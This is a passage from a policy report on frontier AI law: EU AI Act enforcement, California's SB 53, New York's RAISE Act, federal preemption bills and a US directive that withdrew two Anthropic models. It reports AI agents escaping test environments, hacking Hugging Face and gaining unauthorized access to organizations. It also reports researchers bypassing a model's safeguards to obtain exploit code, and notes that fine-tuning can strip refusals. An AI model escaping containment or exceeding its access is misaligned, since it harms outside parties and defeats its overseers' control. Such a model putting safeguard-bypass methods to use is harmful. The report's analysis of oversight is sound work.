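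A recall would be much harder, since the developer can't disable copies that people have already downloaded. Both definitions describe measures that *aim* at a result, so a developer might satisfy the request by making a serious effort, even if most copies remain in use. The Commission has not said what it would expect, and no court has decided the question.

Modified versions complicate matters further. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only by using more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, the threshold is:

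2.4 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 8 × 10^24 operations

Removing a model's refusals might take 10^21 operations, one eight-thousandth of the amount that would trigger the Article 55 duties, so a person who does this and republishes the model has none of those duties. The Commission can send its request to the original developer, but that developer doesn't control the copy.

A recall could still help, because large cloud companies would probably stop offering the model, European businesses would avoid building products on it, and casual users would find it harder to obtain. This would matter most for harms from wide and careless use, and much less for a small group that wants a weapon and already has the files. The request also would not bind copies hosted outside Europe.

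Some models above the threshold were public before the duties began. Meta published Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, in July 2024. Training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and by then people will have been copying Llama 3.1 for three years. Since a recall can't retrieve those copies, the threat of one makes more sense as a way to make developers careful about future releases.

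### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the ceiling for breaking one of the outright bans as 7% or €35 million. The 3% figure becomes the higher one once turnover passes €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

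The €15 million figure applies to smaller companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could pay 30% of its revenue, more than it would under a purely percentage-based fine. But a start-up that has raised billions from investors might accept that fine for the sake of a successful launch. A fine would also be harder to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. Foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU, who has to resign and inform the AI Office if the developer appears to be breaking the rules, but the representative can't make the developer pay.

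For the first year, from August 2025, the AI Office worked with signatories and treated incomplete compliance as good faith. Full enforcement began in August 2026, and its first known test concerns containment rather than release. That summer, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient. The office then sent formal requests for information.

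Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who said that the Commission had only sent requests so far and was assessing the replies. Four months into enforcement, the Commission had therefore opened no formal proceedings against either company and fined neither.

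### The dispute over research

The two companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers are still using for research. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets these provisions to mean that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Constantin reports that lawyers made the same objection to the Commission's inquiry.

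The Commission has several possible answers. The exclusion covers only work done before release, so it would not clearly protect tests of a model already on sale. Article 55 mentions risks that stem from a model's development. According to the Commission's FAQ, the duties begin when a model crosses the compute threshold, which may be long before release. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) indicates that a developer that builds a model with systemic risk into a system for its own internal use can count as having put the model on the market.

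The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation. Neither company intended its agents to escape, so the incidents may not qualify, even though an agent that breaks into another company's servers is plainly acting in the real world. The lawyers' reading has decent support in the text, but the Commission's better fits a law meant to cover the risks of development. Still, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg only that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

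The outcome will affect open-weight releases even though neither incident involved one. If the exclusion is broad, the Commission may have little power over a model until its developer releases it. That would be tolerable for hosted models, but it would stop the Commission from intervening in an open release before the weights are public, which is the only time intervention can fully work. If its reading prevails, the Commission could demand test results and request restrictions while the weights are still private.

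### How hard is each text to change?

The EU's rules on frontier models come from several texts, and the ones that contain most of the detail are the easiest to alter.

| Text | How it changes | Who can stop a change |
|---|---|---|
| The Act's duties and fines | New legislation, which the Commission must propose | The European Parliament or the Council, where member states' governments sit |
| The 10^25 threshold | A delegated act, a rule that the Commission adopts under powers in the Act | The Parliament or the Council, by objecting within three months, or six if either extends the period |
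| The Code of Practice | Redrafting, or replacement by a technical standard | The Commission can find a new version inadequate |
| The guidelines | The Commission issues new ones | Nobody directly, though the EU's Court of Justice can reject the Commission's interpretation |

The Digital Omnibus is the best evidence on the first row. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on 13 May 2026, and the Parliament voted on 16 June. The law took effect on 27 July, about eight months after the proposal. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The first of those duties had been due to apply six days after the Omnibus took effect.

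The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which, according to the law's recitals, made the burden on companies heavier than expected. That may be a fair reason, but the delay also shows that a binding date in an EU statute can move at the last minute if enough governments agree that compliance costs too much. Developers of general-purpose models could make a similar case if rivals outside Europe were publishing comparable models without the same duties.

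The Omnibus loosened parts of the Act but left intact the duties in Article 55 and the power to request a recall. It also added the ban on sexual imagery and strengthened the AI Office's control over systems that a company builds on its own model. The office can now inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that defy it. This gives it more leverage over a chatbot than over model weights that a developer publishes without a product.

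An eight-month wait is too long for a developer that wants to escape a duty just before a planned release. Changing the threshold could be quicker and would attract less attention. The Commission must update the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and it could reasonably decide that 10^25 now covers too many ordinary models. If it raised the threshold to 10^26, the developer in the example would no longer have to notify anyone or assess systemic risk, unless the Commission designated its model individually.

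The Code is less protected from change. The Act allows developers to rely on it only until a harmonized European standard appears, so the signatories' commitment not to proceed with an unacceptable risk will survive only if the standard's writers include it. If the Code proves inadequate, the Commission can instead impose common rules, subject to a vote by member states' representatives. Those rules would bind Meta as well as the signatories. The guidelines are the easiest to change. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and they contain the rule that exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes a published model.

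## What do California and New York law require before release?

California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model. Neither state's law sets a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back. Unlike the EU, both legislatures passed bills that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed that state's bill. New York's governor signed the other after legislators had agreed to replace it, and the replacement left out the ban.

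### How two bans disappeared

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's bill, SB 1047. According to LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely before training it. The bill would also have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that outside auditors would have checked the leading companies' safety practices every year. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

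Newsom objected that a law limited to the largest models could give the public false confidence, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That can't have been his only objection, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, is also limited to the largest models. SB 53 lacks the earlier bill's ban, shutdown requirement and audits. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that one draft kept a mild form of the audit requirement, with annual audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped it before the final vote.

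Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* explains that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She then reached a compromise with the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, and signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one.

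| | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
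| Special protection for staff who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The complaint has some merit, because a developer that wants to obey a ban on unreasonable risk has to guess where a court would draw the line, and nobody has much experience of drawing it for AI models. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness to dangerous products. Legislators removed the ban, although they could have answered the complaint by defining the risk more tightly or having a regulator define it.

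The ban remained law for about three months. Before signing it, Hochul had secured the agreement to amend it, so developers had little reason to plan around it. Its history therefore doesn't show how well a release ban lasts once a rival publishes comparable weights. It is better evidence about the earlier stage, when the companies a rule would restrain can still bargain over the text.

### What SB 53 requires

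SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations or has started to. The count includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds later, so a model can cross the line after its main training run:

8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 operations

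A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers have to write a safety framework, and only they face fines under SB 53. A start-up with billions in investment and $400 million in revenue must still publish a basic report on a new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

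A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside evaluators, securing unreleased weights, and reviewing the safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

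When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can publish the report at the same time as the model, and may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

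The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company is following its framework. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

A developer can therefore report that a model poses a severe risk and then release it, provided its own framework allows that. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that SB 53 also doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use. The group supports SB 53 as a first step on transparency, but quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

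### Publishing weights counts as deployment

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights allows all four, so the transparency report is due when a developer openly releases a new frontier model's weights. The definition excludes access given mainly to help develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can share weights with a group of testers without having to publish the report. It would struggle to argue that a public download page exists mainly for evaluation.

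The reporting requirement may have a gap for models that start out closed. The report is due for a *new* frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. If a developer sells hosted access to a model and later publishes the same weights unchanged, the model is arguably neither, even though publishing the weights makes the release irreversible. Meta's voluntary framework closes this gap by requiring an updated report. If Meta uses that framework to comply with SB 53, the law would make the promise enforceable, but another developer could leave it out of its own framework.

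The definition of catastrophic risk is strict on marginal risk. A developer may disregard the danger from information that a model gives out if people can already find it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a general-purpose model. This means a developer can cite a textbook, but not a rival's open-weight model, to exclude a risk from the definition. The developer may still decide in its framework that a risk of this kind is acceptable when a rival's model poses it too.

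People who modify published weights mostly fall outside the law. A person counts as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, the full 10^26 operations, which is far more than anyone needs to remove a model's refusals. The original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model with less compute, but only for developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million in total. The amendments also removed this coverage of distilled models.

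### Bound by a document the company can rewrite

Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

Suppose a developer's framework rules out publishing the weights of any model that gives significant help with biological weapons, unless the safeguards survive fine-tuning. On 1 June its staff find that a new model gives such help and that fine-tuning removes the safeguards. If the developer publishes the weights the next day, it has broken its framework and the state can fine it. If it instead amends the framework on 2 June to allow the release and publishes the weights on 3 June, it is in a much better position, and it has until 2 July to post the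 new text and explain the change.

California's Attorney General could argue that the duty is to comply with a published framework, so an unpublished amendment doesn't count. That reading is reasonable, and no court has ruled on it. But the developer could avoid the argument by publishing the amendment on the morning of the release.

The law still makes this manoeuvre more awkward. The developer must summarize the alarming test result in its transparency report and publish its justification, and neither may be misleading. Staff responsible for assessing these risks can go to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them if they reasonably believe that it has broken the law or put the public in serious danger. A developer that cares about its reputation might well hold back to avoid the embarrassment, but if a rival has already released a model, the developer could cite that release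 as its justification.

SB 53's fines add little incentive to withhold a model. In the earlier example, the developer stood to lose $300 million by withholding one. At $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove 300 violations before the fines matched that loss, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether a single release can count as more than one. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the EU can impose a fine of 3%. The fines in the original RAISE Act would also have been small compared with such a loss, so that law would have depended more on developers' reluctance to do something plainly illegal.

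A developer could use SB 53 to bind itself more tightly. The law requires a developer's safety framework to describe how the developer updates it, and requires the developer to comply with the framework. If the framework required 90 days' public notice before the developer loosened any threshold or changed the notice rule itself, loosening a threshold without that notice would break the law. That would bring the policy closer to a credible commitment, but SB 53 gives developers little reason to adopt such a rule.

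Anthropic's approach shows that the law may cover little of what a company does to restrain itself. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, though the two cover many of the same dangers, including weapons and loss of control. Two months later, it removed the promise to pause from the voluntary policy, which it did not regard as binding under SB 53.

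The Attorney General might dispute that division. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition. Even if a court agreed with the Attorney General, Anthropic would probably not have broken the law, because it published the new version and explained its reasons, as the statute requires for a material change. Either way, the ban on misleading statements covers both documents, so Anthropic could not lawfully claim to be following a safeguard it had abandoned.

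A company has good reason to keep its voluntary policy separate from the framework that SB 53 requires. If missing any ambitious goal in the policy carried a fine, lawyers would cut the goals down to what the company was certain to meet. The separation will still disappoint anyone who hoped the law would hold developers to their strongest promises. SB 53 requires a company to have a framework, follow it while it is in force and be honest about it, but the company decides how much restraint the framework contains.

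### New York's regulator

New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's SB 53. It copies much of SB 53, including the definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk, but a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers, will administer it. The office can write rules to implement the law and can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. Another California department can recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027 to keep up with technology, but the legislature has to pass them.

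New York also has the only real precondition for release in either law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee toward the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and certain owners, and the company renews it at least every two years. Neither the statement nor the fee concerns how dangerous a model is, so a developer that has filed and paid can release whatever its framework permits. The requirement does give the regulator an income and a list of the companies it supervises, which it would need if legislators ever asked it to do more.

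DFS already collects reports of cyber incidents from the firms it oversees, and that experience could help. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential AI safety reports between states. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the AI office had just hired its first full-time employee.

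Hochul said at the time that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", but it is doubtful that the office could do so by itself. A rule about what companies must report would fit easily within its powers, but a company that challenged a rule against dangerous releases could point out that legislators had just deleted such a rule.

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists a third state law, Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027. Congress could preempt all these laws, as the White House has urged it to do.

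### Enforcement so far

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI's reading of the framework depended on the model being unable to work on its own for long periods, but the company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests.

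Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that OpenAI should have admitted that it hadn't followed its plan or updated it before the release. The law can punish that kind of lapse. If OpenAI had amended the plan a week earlier, the release might have been safe from challenge. Instead, it gave its explanation in the safety report released with the model, which left it open to the charge that it had broken the rule as written. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty has become public.

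In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Under the law's definition, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

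Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation that month and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, as the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records. Fifteen states also joined in demanding information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued on 16 November.

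The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* doesn't cite SB 53. It cites two older statutes: the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, roughly a danger or obstruction that affects a whole community. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an inadequate environment, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights the further accusation that the company obstructed the investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

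Breaking one's own policies is close to what SB 53 penalizes, and since the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under that law. SB 53 provides only a fine for a breach of its framework or reporting rules, but under the older laws California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct. Such an order could restrain a developer far more than a $1 million fine would. The state still has to prove its case, and the suit concerns how OpenAI tests models rather than whether it may release them.

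Four days earlier, advocacy groups had asked for a much broader order. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they sued five companies to halt further development. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names the five as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups could not have sued for SB 53's fines, because only the Attorney General can recover them.

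New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act, which has not yet taken effect. The DFS office opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit.

### Did disclosure replace restraint or prepare for it?

Supporters of disclosure can argue that legislators need to know what developers are doing before they can sensibly forbid any of it. SB 53's preamble anticipates further legislation as smaller companies' models become more dangerous, and Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law was designed to be updated. SB 53 had made OpenAI's framework binding, which is the only reason The Midas Project could accuse the company of breaking the law. New York copied most of SB 53 within months. After the summer's attack,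 OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

In both states, however, the legislature passed a ban and ended up with disclosure requirements. California's law seems to have made the retreat easier in New York by giving Hochul a finished text to offer in place of the ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom had presented the law as a blueprint for other states. A blueprint can also limit how strict other states' laws are, because a company facing a stricter bill elsewhere can ask why it should meet two standards. But without a California law to copy, Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act, leaving New York with neither a ban nor a regulator.

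Wiener now says that vetoing SB 1047 was a mistake and that the bill would have covered the OpenAI incident. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. Wiener was running for Congress and defending his own bill, so his claim deserves some skepticism. The bill's release ban might not have applied to models that OpenAI was still testing. Its audits support his claim better, since an outside auditor might have noticed that the test environment leaked. The investigators who examined the attack had to accept OpenAI's terms, which covered only 18 days and excluded how well its safeguards had worked.

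The statutes have so far replaced restraint with disclosure, but they also give the states some of what they would need to restore it: definitions, reporting channels and, in New York, a regulator with its own funding. Audits would be the natural next step, because they would show whether companies follow their frameworks and give legislators evidence for a ban. But a company could still loosen its framework first. To guard against that, a state would have to set its own minimum standard, or at least make a developer wait between weakening a threshold and releasing a model that the old threshold would have blocked.

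## Can federal action replace or override the state laws?

Congress could set the minimum standard for safety frameworks that California and New York left out of their laws, and override those laws in the same bill. By early December 2026 it had done neither. California's SB 53 was still in force, and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. But the federal government had shown it could stop a release without a new law. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, then allowed them back less than three weeks later.

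### How preemption works

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can bar states from regulating a subject, and courts can refuse to apply a state law that conflicts with a federal one. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order alone, because such an order directs federal agencies and can't give them powers they lack.

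The Trump administration has therefore turned to Congress and the courts. On 11 December 2025 President Trump told the White House science office to recommend a law preempting state rules that conflict with the administration's AI policy, according to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, but could not regulate AI development. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are obvious targets because they regulate developers.

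The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department has intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Winning that case would remove one state's law, which covers a different subject from SB 53. To overturn SB 53 in court, the administration would need to show that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law.

### What would happen to SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

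Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from regulating AI development but let them regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thought the draft could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers. In exchange, developers would have had federal duties on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but opposed passing it without changes such as narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

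In July the two representatives introduced the frontier provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. Despite the word "new", the summary names three existing laws as targets: SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. General laws would remain in force. California's case against OpenAI relies on such laws, so it could probably continue.

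The bill would also fix some of the state laws' main weaknesses. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and an outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own framework. A developer could still loosen its framework, but only down to the federal minimum. A start-up with $400 million in revenue is exempt from SB 53's fines, but it would count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

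The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Safeguards would count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard leaves a lot of room for argument, because a developer can describe a model's benefits much more easily than anyone can measure them.

The bill could also end state duties before their replacements are ready, if preemption began on the day it became law. Officials would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements, and the largest developers could have a year after the first verifier is licensed before they had to hire one. Supporters quoted by Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases, asked the sponsors to prevent this gap. The sponsors argue in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to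 Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that developers need one national standard instead of a patchwork. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on another bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would override state AI laws and require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published a text, so the bill's effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act was uncertain. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that this bill would also override some state laws, and that Anthropic called the override wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

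### How the government stopped a release in June

In April, before the government intervened, Anthropic judged a Mythos model too dangerous for the public and chose to offer it only to the government and a few dozen companies, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

The White House had been preparing an executive order on reviewing such models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness, and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The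 director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model whose only unusual danger was biological would therefore seem to fall outside the framework.

The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also leaves agencies' existing powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

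On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two models were the same underlying model, with much stronger safeguards on Fable. Researchers at Amazon then got past those safeguards and had Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

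At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. HSF Kramer reports that the department gave it 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser. Sacks said that the technique could make a cyberweapon usable, and that Commerce acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later found that every model it tested,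 including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was arguing that Fable's marginal risk was small. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could test the claim.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group instead of the public. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices had requested the limit, and that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration would approve customers case by case. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks. Fortune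 (2026) notes that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had also agreed to security commitments, including early government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and computing power for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

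### Was the directive lawful?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use.

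These rules are hard to apply to a hosted model because its users never receive the weights. In three opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had concluded that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. The letter also covered people of every foreign nationality, although the second ground concerns particular countries.

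The government could reply that a model's answers count as controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build a cyberweapon, as Rozenshtein suggests they might. It could also argue that giving foreign companies access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because they can use its answers to train their own models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this second argument unconvincing, because export rules let companies share the machine-readable form of a program with foreign nationals in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

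On the public evidence, the government had a reasonable security concern but doubtful authority to issue such a broad order. Controlling the weights themselves would have fitted the law better, as long as Anthropic kept them private, because export rules generally exclude published material.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose customer of Anthropic with software developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) notes that Anthropic was not a party. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably made most of the case moot, and no ruling is publicly known. The legal question is therefore still open, and Commerce could send another letter.

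### Executive discretion or a statute?

Commerce stopped both models within hours and lifted the controls after eighteen days. By comparison, Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, and New York's law will take effect more than a year after Hochul first signed it. Repealing either state law would take a legislature a similarly long time.

There is a good case for letting officials use discretion. They may have classified evidence that they can't show a legislature, and nobody can write a statute in advance for every way of defeating a model's safeguards. Discretion also makes mistakes easier to correct. When Anthropic offered a better classifier, Commerce could drop the restriction without waiting for a judge or a vote in Congress.

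But the letter did not specify the security concern, so Anthropic had to infer what it needed to fix. The order was also crude, cutting off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that the defence secretary, whose department was in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Even if hostility toward Anthropic played no part, other developers could not learn from the decision what would make their own models unacceptable. Officials can also end restraint that depends on their discretion whenever they want.

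Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set standards and a process for such decisions. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says it should do so through a transparent process set by statute. The bills differ considerably in how they would provide this power.

| Proposal | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|
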